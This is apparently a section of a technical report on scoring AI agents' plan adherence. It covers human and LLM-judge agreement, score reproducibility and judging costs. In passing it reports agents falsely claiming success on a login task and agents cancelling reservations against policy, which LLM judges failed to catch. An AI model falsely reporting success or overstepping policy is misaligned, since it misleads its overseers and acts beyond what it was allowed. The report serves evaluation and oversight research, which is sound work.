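The second person checked existing grades instead of grading the traces independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two people agree on adherence. A person who sees that a colleague gave a trace a 2 may accept it, even if they would have given it a 1. The judge's 86.4 percent would look poor if two independent graders had agreed on 95 percent of the merged levels, but excellent if they had agreed on 80 percent.

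The same judge does worse when scored on individual errors. It caught 58 of the 65 adherence errors, but its precision was only 52.3 percent, which implies about 53 false alarms. Jia and colleagues point out that the original annotators missed some errors, so some of these apparent false alarms could be real errors.

The published numbers suggest another explanation for the judge's 53 false alarms. The reported accuracy of 78.7 percent matches a count over the 281 annotated errors in the test set, 216 of which people had assigned only to other dimensions. If accuracy was computed this way, the false alarms are real errors that the judge reported as adherence problems and people classified as something else. That is bad for diagnosis, but less serious than flagging an agent that followed its plan. The precision figure would then not show how often the judge flags a run that followed the plan.

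### Success and subgoals

Most human labels on agent traces record whether the agent completed its task, which is simpler to judge than whether it carried out its plan. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), six experts labelled the runs of web agents for success, side effects and repetitive loops. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026), nine graduate students labelled the runs of agents that operate Android phones.

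In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected much finer labels on agents that operate desktop computers. They divided each task into about nine subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing the one before. For every step of a run, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

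| Study | Question | Sample | Raters | Agreement between people | Best scorer against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | Did the actions preserve the plan's structure? | 100 traces | two | 71%, kappa 0.35 | kappa 0.31 and 0.34 (rule-based program) |
| Jia and colleagues | How well did the agent follow its plan? | 59 test traces | one, plus a verifier | not measured | 86.4% on three levels (LLM) |
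| Lù and colleagues | Did the agent reach the goal? | 1,302 traces | one expert, with a second for some traces | 89.3% | precision 69.8% (LLM) |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 931 traces | two to four | 88.4% | accuracy 90.9% (LLM) |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Did the agent complete each subgoal? | 2,814 subgoals in 305 tasks | annotator and reviewer | kappa 0.940 for completion labels on steps | 94.1% of subgoals (LLM) |

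The last column mixes several statistics, so its values are not a ranking.

The 89.3 percent in the study by Lù and colleagues comes from only one of four agents on one of five benchmarks. The kappa for that figure would be about 0.79 if half the agent's runs succeeded, but only 0.41 if one in ten did. In the phone study, 52.8 percent of runs succeeded, so an agreement of 88.4 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77, more than twice the kappa for plan structure.

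The best phone judge is probably a little worse than one person at matching the final human label. It matched that label on 90.9 percent of traces, while two people matched each other on 88.4 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the annotators settled the final label by discussion when they disagreed. Suppose every trace had two raters and discussion never changed a label on which they agreed. One of the two would match the final label on each of the 11.6 percent of traces where they disagreed, so the average person would match it on 88.4 + 5.8, or 94.2 percent of all traces.

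### What the success studies imply for plan scoring

Lù and colleagues also tested the official rule-based checks of their benchmarks. When these checks marked a run as successful, the experts agreed 84 percent of the time, but the checks missed 44 percent of the runs the experts considered successful. An agent may find a valid solution that the rules don't cover. Oota and colleagues' program could easily have the same weakness, since it matches planned steps to actions by fixed rules.

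LLM judges had the opposite problem of counting failed runs as successes. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, found 83 percent of the successful runs, but experts judged 30 percent of the runs it called successful to be failures. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer judges may do better.

The questions about side effects and loops are closer to plan scoring than the question about success, because they concern how the agent acted. A smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, did badly on both. At most 7 percent of its warnings about side effects were correct. It found 59 percent of the runs with loops when it received the agent's actions and reasoning but not the final page, and only 17 percent when it also received a screenshot and a text description of that page. The extra material was accurate, but it seems to have distracted the judge from the actions. A plan judge that receives the final state of the environment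 could have the same problem.

The phone study gives evaluators reason to be cautious about scoring each plan unit separately. In one of its methods, an LLM divides the task into essential states, checks each one against the screenshots, and uses the results to decide whether the agent succeeded. This method was 78.1 to 83.7 percent accurate, depending on the model. A simple prompt with a sample of screenshots from the whole run was more accurate with every model, at 84.9 to 90.9 percent.

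The LLM may have invented unnecessary states, which would make a successful run fail the check. This is less likely when the units come from the agent's own plan. But a method that needs every verdict to be right can be less accurate than one overall judgement, even though it gives more useful detail.

On phones, most of the evidence was in the text. The one method that mainly reads a text log of actions and screen elements reached 88.2 percent with GPT-5-mini. This is mildly encouraging for NLI models, which can't read screenshots. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which an evaluator could run locally, reached 85.7 percent with the simple prompt, about five points below the best hosted model. These results don't show how well a much smaller NLI classifier would do.

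### The cost of judging subgoals

Wang, Zhang and colleagues set a very high standard for their human labels. Annotators had to pass English and Linux tests, and spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. A more experienced reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work. The project took more than 5,000 hours.

Kappas between the annotator and the reviewer were 0.987 for which subgoal a step targeted, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. The judges had trouble with the same questions as the people, but much more of it. These are the macro F1 scores of the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, next to human performance:

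| Question about each step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The 94.3 for completion somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because it counts only steps where the judge answered the three earlier questions correctly. The share of subgoals given the right final status has no such filter, and on that measure the judge scored 94.1 percent and people scored 95.6 percent. Out of 2,814 subgoals, the judge made about 166 errors and people made about 124.

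The judge's weakness on feasibility would also matter for plans. People labelled 15.3 percent of the relevant steps as aimed at an infeasible subgoal, such as one requiring a menu option that doesn't exist. The judge gave this label to 9.7 percent with reasoning switched off and only 5.1 percent at maximum effort, so more reasoning made it less likely to label a subgoal infeasible. If an agent declares a step that turns out to be impossible, such a judge will tend to fault the agent for skipping it.

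The paper also reports total judging costs. The token counts imply that each total covers all 305 tasks, so dividing by 305 gives the cost per task.

| Judge and reasoning effort | Subgoals judged correctly | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 94.1% | $249.60 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 83.8% | $188.99 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 93.9% | $155.04 | $0.51 |
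| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 91.5% | $95.36 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum | 91.2% | $15.45 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 84.3% | $9.53 | $0.03 |

Luna at maximum effort costs about one sixteenth as much as Sol and judges 2.9 percentage points fewer subgoals correctly. It is a good choice for an evaluator who only needs to know which subgoals the agent completed. It is a worse choice for judging each step, because its macro F1 on progress is 52.8, compared with 74.7 for Sol.

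All three judges are hosted OpenAI models. Each request contained a whole run, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors because the requests were too large. The results therefore don't show how a local judge would compare.

### Single steps and whole plans

Human raters agreed far more about whether a step completed a subgoal (kappa 0.940) than about whether the agent preserved the structure of its plan (kappa 0.35). This is probably partly because the first question is more concrete, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

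The OSWorld-Pro subgoals were unusually clean because people corrected the LLM's drafts and removed tasks with unclear goals, whereas the agents in Oota and colleagues' study wrote their own plans, including steps such as "Go to that location". The OSWorld-Pro raters also had more training than most studies could provide. In a fair test, the same raters would answer both questions about the same traces.

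Raters also have more chances to disagree about a whole plan than about one step. Suppose two people agree on each unit with probability 0.95, independently of the other units. For a plan with six units, about the average on ALFWorld, they agree on every unit with probability 0.95^6, or 74 percent. They may still reach the same overall verdict after disagreeing about a unit, for instance if both find the plan broken but for different reasons. So two people who agree on only 71 percent of whole plans could still agree on more than nine in ten single units.

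The same calculation makes OSWorld-Pro look less exceptional. People judged 95.6 percent of subgoals correctly, and an average task has 9.2 subgoals. If errors were independent, people would judge every subgoal correctly in about 66 percent of tasks (0.956^9.2). The real figure should be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, but agreement on a yes-or-no question about the whole task would still be much lower than agreement on subgoals.

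In the study by Jia and colleagues, how concrete a criterion is doesn't by itself predict how often the judge agrees with the human rater. Whether an agent called a tool correctly seems more concrete than whether its reasoning was consistent, yet the judge matched the rater on 72.5 percent of traces for tool calling and 88.1 percent for logical consistency.

A judge's instructions may matter more than the name of the criterion. Jia and colleagues also tested the execution efficiency judge on 17 traces from a data-analysis agent, with custom instructions to check whether the agent's database query matched what the user wanted. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.2 percent of these traces, compared with 35.6 percent of the research traces. Its much more specific task may explain the difference, but the agents and grading scales also differed, and 17 traces are very few.

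Raters can also disagree about what counts as one unit. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans based on expert annotations with plans that an LLM wrote for the same 104 web tasks. The expert-based plans averaged 3.0 steps, and the LLM's plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5. The LLM's plans split about 30 percent of the expert steps into several smaller ones.

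The way raters divide a plan into units can change the adherence score without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a plan has three steps and the agent skips one, so its adherence is 0.67. If another rater divides the skipped step into three units, the plan has five units, the agent completed two, and adherence is 0.40. Raters need to agree on the list of units before they label the trace, or differences in how they divided the plan will look like disagreements about what the agent did.

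Some units are also only partly right. In one of Aghzal and colleagues' examples, the expert step is to search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, and the LLM's step filters for cars made before 2015. They count this as a partial match. If raters could choose only "carried out" or "not carried out", one could reasonably accept a search like that and another could reasonably reject it.

Aghzal and colleagues also used an LLM to judge whether the agent had completed each subgoal, and checked some of the judge's outputs by hand. The judge's verdict determined whether the agent moved on, tried again or made a new plan. When a judge is part of the agent's loop, a wrong verdict changes the rest of the trace. Human raters who label the finished trace can identify the wrong verdict, but they can't tell what the agent would have done after a correct one.

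### Scorers other than LLM judges

These studies compared LLM judges and rule-based programs with human labels. None tested an NLI model, but the labels could still be useful for testing one. Lù and colleagues have released their benchmark. Jia and colleagues plan to release their re-annotated research traces, which would be more relevant because the agents state explicit plans.

Aegis' *The Justification Gap in 14,285 Tau-Bench Tool Calls* measures a gap between what an agent declares and what it does. It covers 1,960 customer-service runs from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline requests. It isn't the missing test, because it doesn't use an NLI model, human labels or the agents' plans.

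Aegis is a software library for controlling what agents may do. Its scorer uses keywords in each tool's name to estimate the possible impact of a call on six scales, such as destruction of data and exposure of private information. In this study, the developer set the "declared" impact to zero for every call instead of asking the agents, so the gap between declared and estimated impact is just the estimate. An agent that followed its plan would therefore get the same score as one that ignored it.

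The library approved 90.3 percent of the calls and marked the other 9.7 percent, roughly 1,385 calls, for human review. Of the marked calls, 695 were to one tool, which looks up a customer's ID from an email address. The tool only reads data, but the word "email" in its name matches three separate keyword lists. The library gives the same result on every run, so it marks these calls every time. The developer acknowledges that these calls, about half of those marked for review, are false positives.

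## Repeated scoring of the same trace

Suppose a developer changes an agent and its average plan adherence rises from 0.70 to 0.74. If the scorer now also gives the old traces 0.74, the agent hasn't improved. To compare agents, an evaluator needs a scorer that gives the same trace the same score each time. How hard this is to achieve depends on where and when the evaluator rescores the trace.

A score is easiest to reproduce in a second run on the same machine on the same day. An NLI model makes no random choices, so the evaluator only has to keep the text pairs, the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the settings the same. An LLM judge usually picks its words partly at random, so the evaluator also has to turn off that randomness, as well as keep the prompt the same. Even then, the score may change.

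To get the same score on another machine, a colleague also needs the same software versions and preferably the same type of GPU. With a hosted judge, the evaluator doesn't choose the machine, and two calls a minute apart may run on different machines.

To get the same score next year, the evaluator needs a stored copy of everything used to produce it, including the model's weights. This is possible with a local model, whether it is an NLI model or an LLM judge. Users of a hosted judge can't store its weights, so they depend on the provider to keep the same version available.

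### Why temperature zero is not enough

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how it picks one. At a high temperature it often picks less likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from an AI company, explains that the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

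(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

An evaluator can send the same trace to a server twice and get slightly different probabilities, mainly because of how the server groups requests. It processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, so the probabilities can change if the server is busier the second time. People often attribute the variation to the GPU doing thousands of operations in parallel that finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on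 a GPU, the result was exactly the same each time.

This usually changes nothing, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later differences produced the other variants, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

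Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are correct. Similarly, 80 different texts from a judge could all contain the same grade. The grade is probably more likely to vary if the judge writes a long assessment first, because two tokens can nearly tie in more places. An assessment that opens with the skipped garbage can may end in a lower grade than one that opens with the four completed steps.

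Batch-invariant kernels fix this. They are low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. They are also slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved version. Thinking Machines released the kernels with an example for vLLM, an open program for serving models.

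Long traces need extra care because a server may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, and both can change the order in which numbers are added. Evaluators who run their own server can test the server by scoring one trace alone, scoring it again among a hundred others, and comparing the full text of the judge's answers. Even if the answers match, a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers.

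### How often judges change their verdicts

Several studies have measured how consistently LLM judges score the same text, although on tasks other than plan adherence. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open-weight models judge the same texts three times at temperature 0.6. On the SummaC benchmark, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. The last three columns show balanced accuracy against human labels on SummaC.

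| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (mean ± SD) | Majority of three runs | Random choice off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict across all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. All three judges ran on hardware that the researchers controlled, so running a judge locally doesn't make it repeatable if the evaluator leaves random sampling on.

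Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching it off lowers accuracy. The evidence is weak, because the drops are only 0.2 to 0.7 points and none exceeds the standard deviation between single runs. A majority vote gives a more convincing gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points, but takes three times as many calls.

A majority vote also helps least where it would be most useful. If a judge gives its usual verdict on a trace with probability q, and the runs are independent, then:

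P(majority of three runs gives the usual verdict) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For a clear trace with q = 0.9, this is 0.97. For a borderline trace with q = 0.6, it is only 0.65.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that the variation is very uneven across tasks. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.3 and 13.9 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task, but the medians were only 4 and 6 percent. Each judge had eight tasks on which the rate exceeded 20 percent. On average, three runs were enough for a 90 percent chance that their majority matched the 50-run majority, but the less stable half of the tasks needed 15. The answers in each pair were deliberately similar in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases should vary less.

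At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's computing, but the study also randomized which answer came first. A judge that favours the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed, even if it always gave the same output for the same prompt. The temperature-zero test also used only ten runs per task, which tends to give a slightly lower rate than 50 runs for the same judge. These figures therefore don't show how much variation batching causes.

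Some hosted judges are much more consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature zero and gave 94 percent of them the same score in all three runs.

An average over many traces varies less than single verdicts, because some of the changes cancel out. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That width is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking, and two versions of the same agent may well score just as close together.

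The correlation between two runs can be low even when the scores change little. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which tests how well LLMs write reusable instructions for agents, ran its judge twice on three tasks. The rank correlation between the runs was 0.76 for whether an agent could carry out the instructions and 0.61 for safety. But the safety scores moved by only 0.10 on average, and many were at the top of the scale, so small changes could reorder them. Adherence scores could behave the same way if most agents follow their plans closely.

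### The same mistake every time

Suppose a plan unit is to put the tomato in the microwave, but the trace shows only that the agent took the tomato out. If an NLI model gives this pair an entailment score of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, it credits the unit in all 100 runs, and a careful human rater would disagree every time. An LLM judge that rejects the unit in 80 of 100 runs is less repeatable but much more accurate here, and a majority vote over several of its runs would usually give the right answer.

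*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a similar problem in an LLM judge. The study used 2,160 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, where agents must follow a written policy. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2 percent of cases. But its verdict matched the benchmark's own check, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2 percent of cases.

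Both percentages include agreement expected by chance. The published counts imply that the judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 runs, or about 96 percent, and two calls that pass almost everything will nearly always agree. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.8 between the judge's two calls and only about 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark.

The most serious errors involve 11 runs in which human raters confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should not have. In one, the agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy doesn't allow it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed all 11 runs, both with and without the policy, and passed 10 when it received the full transcripts instead of shortened ones. More calls to the same judge would hardly have helped, and a stronger model still passed six of the runs.

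Im also tested a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. It flagged all 11 runs, but this was guaranteed, because a run could only be among the 11 if the agent had made an unexpected change. The rule gives the same result every time, but it accepts any change when the task calls for one, so it would always pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. Human raters found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 of the 120 runs they labelled, and the rule caught only 24 of these.

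Repeating a prompt can hide a judge's bias toward one answer position, because the answers stay in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Two of them, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 although their verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Even with every pair presented in both orders, Qwen3 8B's preference for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

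### Changed and withdrawn models

The name of a hosted model may be an alias that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Im's settings list an agent model under a dated name, gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, but a judge only as gpt-4.1-mini. A dated name is safer because it should always refer to the same version, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model or withdraw the model.

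Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a new model version can change scores. Twelve hosted models graded student essays, some of them on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons of an older model with its successor, the average score shifted, by up to 133 points. If adherence scores shifted by the same share of their scale, an agent's average could drop from 0.70 to 0.57 without any change in its traces. Each model had its own name, so the study shows how scores could change when a provider moves an alias to a new version, but not how often providers do this.

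To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals during the study. At one point, Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 12 checks because its provider had classed it as a legacy model and the service rejected the requests. It had already graded the Portuguese essays but could not grade the English ones. Jia and colleagues mostly used this model in their tests of plan adherence, so anyone trying to repeat their measurements may face the same problem.

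Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100. An evaluator can do the same with traces. If the scores from the old and new judges differ with a standard deviation of s per trace, the 95 percent interval for the average shift over n traces is roughly:

average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.09 for 20 traces and 0.04 for 100. Twenty traces would be enough to detect a drop from 0.70 to 0.57, but probably not one from 0.70 to 0.67.

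The main result of the browser-agent tests described earlier, a 38 percent rate of false success reports on a login task, came from 89 runs of Llama 3.3 70B hosted by Groq, which then removed the model. The developer had locked the configuration, recorded the model's name for every run and published the raw traces, but could no longer rerun the experiment. The developer also couldn't take the next step, which was to have the agent check the page after each action and see whether the failures stopped, because the two remaining models didn't fail on this task.

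Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, so someone could still run the model elsewhere, but another host may use different software or numerical precision. The failure rate on Groq varied from 10 to 60 percent between sessions, even with the same code and prompt and at temperature zero, so it would take many runs to find out whether the model behaved the same way on a new host.

Groq's model was the agent, not the judge. When a provider withdraws a judge, the old traces and verdicts remain, but the evaluator can't score new traces on the same scale. The simplest solution is to rescore the old traces with the new judge. If there are too many, the evaluator can adjust the new judge's scores using a sample that people have graded. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 graded essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. In one case, the adjustment reduced a false decline of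 133 points to 0.1 points. The adjustment corrects for a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient, but not for its disagreements with people about individual essays.

### Settings to record

No provider can withdraw an NLI model once the evaluator has a copy of it. Batch size can still affect the model's rounding slightly, but the model computes its three probabilities in one pass, so a small difference can't grow as it can when an LLM generates a long text. The difference matters only when a score is very close to the threshold.

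Changes to the settings can have larger effects. Quantization, for example, saves memory by storing the weights with fewer bits, so they are rounded more coarsely. Suppose the unit "The agent heated the tomato" scores 0.52 with the original weights and 0.49 with quantized ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the tomato agent's adherence falls from 0.67 (four of six units) to 0.50 (three of six).

The window size also affects the score. In the earlier example of a 15,000-token trace, halving the windows and the distance between them would double the number of windows from 50 to 100 and raise the chance of crediting an omitted step from about 39 to 63 percent.

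| What to record | Scorer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| exact text of the plan units and the trace as scored | both | an LLM that extracts the plan again may divide it differently |
| version of the weights, with a checksum to verify the file | local models | a new version can shift every score |
| full model name and date of each call | hosted models | the name may be an alias |
| tokenizer version | local models | it determines how the text splits into tokens and where windows end |
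| numerical precision and quantization | local models | both affect rounding |
| software versions, GPU type and batch size | local models | they affect the order of additions |
| window size, overlap and threshold | NLI models | they can change which units pass |
| prompt and rubric | LLM judges | small changes in wording can reverse a verdict |
| temperature, number of runs and rule for combining them | LLM judges | they determine how much random variation remains |

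The wording of the judge's prompt deserves as much care as the temperature. When Yagubyan reworded a judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

A local LLM judge shares much of the NLI model's advantage. Anyone who keeps a copy of Gemma-4-26B, the main judge in Oota and colleagues' study, can still run it if Google stops distributing it. With random sampling turned off and batch-invariant kernels, it should give the same answer each time on the same machine.

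The evaluator should also save every entailment score from an NLI model and the full text of every LLM judge's answer. The evaluator can then apply a new threshold to the old scores, or see where two assessments of the same trace diverged, even if the original model is no longer available.

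## Measured costs and network requirements

The cost of a hosted judge depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. A local NLI model costs nothing per call, but scoring each pair takes computer time.

### The bill for a hosted judge

Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes:

cost = traces × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

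One pass over 10,000 traces of 20,000 tokens each, with a 500-token assessment per trace, uses 200 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as in September. The pass therefore costs $400 for input and $50 for output, or $450 in total.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One pass | Batch price | With 4,000 reasoning tokens per trace |
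|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $22.50 | $11.25 | $42.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $450 | $225 | $850 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $900 | $450 | $1,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,800 | $900 | $3,400 |

Changing provider makes little difference to the price at these levels. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet. Prices do change, though. According to TecAdmin, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubles after 30 November, from $2/$10 to $4/$20.

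The batch price applies to requests that the provider may process later, so it suits finished traces but not an agent that is waiting for a verdict.

Reasoning tokens are text the model generates before its answer, often without showing it to the user. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) counts them as output tokens, billed at the full output price. The 4,000 tokens in the table are an assumption, but they show how a short visible answer can be less than half of the output. In the OSWorld-Pro tests, maximum reasoning effort raised the judges' estimated costs by 32 to 63 percent.

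Some models don't let the evaluator turn reasoning off. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 always reasons, and that Anthropic tells users to leave out the temperature setting. An evaluator who can't set the temperature to zero may also have to pay for several runs per trace.

### When caching saves money

With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when another request starts with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, writing to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and reading from it costs 0.05 times the input price.

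Caching the traces would raise the bill for a single pass from $450 to $550, because no later request would use the stored text. Caching only the rubric makes more sense, because every request includes the same rubric.

Caching the traces saves money when the judge reads each one several times:

| Sonnet 5.5, 10,000 traces | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One assessment per trace | $450 | $550 |
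| Three repeats of the assessment | $1,350 | $690 |
| Six yes/no questions, one per plan unit (500 output tokens in total) | $2,450 | $650 |

Asking about each plan unit separately therefore costs less than 50% more than asking for one overall grade, if the trace comes before the question in the prompt and all six requests fall within five minutes. Batch processing without caching would reduce the cost of the three repeats to $675, about the same as with caching. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts, but a batch may not process related requests close enough together to benefit from the cache.

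### Shorter traces

Input tokens account for 89 percent of the $450, so the length of the trace affects the cost more than the length of the assessment does. In *MCAIR* (2026), a study of unfaithful agents, giving GPT-4o mini the full trace instead of only the final answer raised average token use from 1,160 to 4,960 per run. A plan judge needs the full trace, so the extra tokens are unavoidable.

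In *Our Own Jev* (2026), Weng, Liu and colleagues at PayPal report that a hosted judge sorted coding sessions by topic for $6.30 per 1,000, which would be $63 for 10,000. The judge kept costs down by reading a short summary of each session, with the opening request, counts of the tools used, and facts such as whether a test ran. That is enough to recognize coding work, but not to tell whether the agent ran the test and changed the file in the order its plan required.

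Long traces can also cost more per token. When a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for the whole request. A trace of 99,000 tokens therefore costs about one cent to read, and one of 101,000 tokens costs about five cents.

Evaluation software may send the trace more than once. DeepEval's default mode, for example, extracts and scores in separate steps, so the input cost doubles if both steps receive the full trace.

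Token counts also differ between models. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long videos, gave each judge the same 630 pairs to score, and the hosted judges used between 23.5 and 67.5 million tokens. The safest way to budget is to score 50 traces and multiply the bill by 200.

### Computing time for an NLI model

For an NLI model, the evaluator estimates time instead of tokens:

time = traces × plan units × windows × time per pair

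Suppose each plan has six units, and the evaluator cuts each trace into windows of 400 tokens that start every 350 tokens. A trace of 20,000 tokens then has 57 windows, and the whole job has 10,000 × 6 × 57, or 3.42 million pairs. (Starting a window every 300 tokens, as in the earlier example, gives 67 windows and adds 18 percent.)

At 4 milliseconds per pair, this takes 3.8 hours on one GPU. Director-AI's *Benchmarks*, from the developer of a library that checks LLM output, reports 3.97 milliseconds for a small DeBERTa classifier on an L40S, a data-centre GPU. It also reports 0.5 milliseconds per pair for a larger DeBERTa model in batches of 32, which would cut the time to half an hour.

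The 0.5-millisecond figure is probably for much shorter texts. The ModernBERT paper, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), measured DeBERTaV3-large at 24,600 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. At that speed, the model processes about 12 tokens in half a millisecond. An L40S would have to be more than 30 times faster to process a 400-token window in that time.

The paper's measurements with full 512-token inputs give more realistic estimates:

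| Encoder | Tokens per second | Time per input | 3.42 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base | 70,200 | 7.3 ms | 6.9 hours |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 24,600 | 20.8 ms | 19.8 hours |
| ModernBERT-base | 148,100 | 3.5 ms | 3.3 hours |
| ModernBERT-large | 52,300 | 9.8 ms | 9.3 hours |

A 400-token window with a short hypothesis should take a little less time. The ModernBERT models would first need training on NLI data.

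These speeds also depend on scoring many pairs at once. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives speeds for two encoders, of 149 and 353 million parameters, on an H100, a more powerful data-centre GPU. Each processed about 60 documents per second when documents were sent one at a time, and about 1,100 per second in batches of 32. These were search models rather than NLI models, but an NLI script that sends one pair at a time would also leave most of the GPU's capacity unused.

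An ordinary laptop is far slower. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a small DeBERTa NLI model on an Apple M4 processor and scored 3.9 pairs per second. At that rate, 3.42 million pairs take about ten days. The real job would probably take longer, because they cut their source texts to 800 characters, less than half the length of a 400-token window.

Reading only the beginning of each trace would be quicker but less accurate. When Faujdar and Kadvani scored whole documents in pieces instead of just the first 800 characters, AUROC on summaries rose from 0.567 to 0.683, but this took about 20 times as many NLI calls. Skipping pairs whose actions can't match is a better way to save time. If this left 15 percent of the pairs, the laptop would need about a day and a half.

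Memory is rarely a problem. The DeBERTa-v3-large checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses less than 1 GB of GPU memory. Large batches need more, and Director-AI's test on full legal contracts ran out of memory on a 6 GB card.

### A local LLM judge

A local LLM needs much more memory than an NLI model. The weights of Gemma-4-26B, Oota and colleagues' main judge, take up about 52 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, or less when quantized. *RoboJev* (2026), a judge of robot videos, takes up 55 GB and is meant for an 80 GB GPU.

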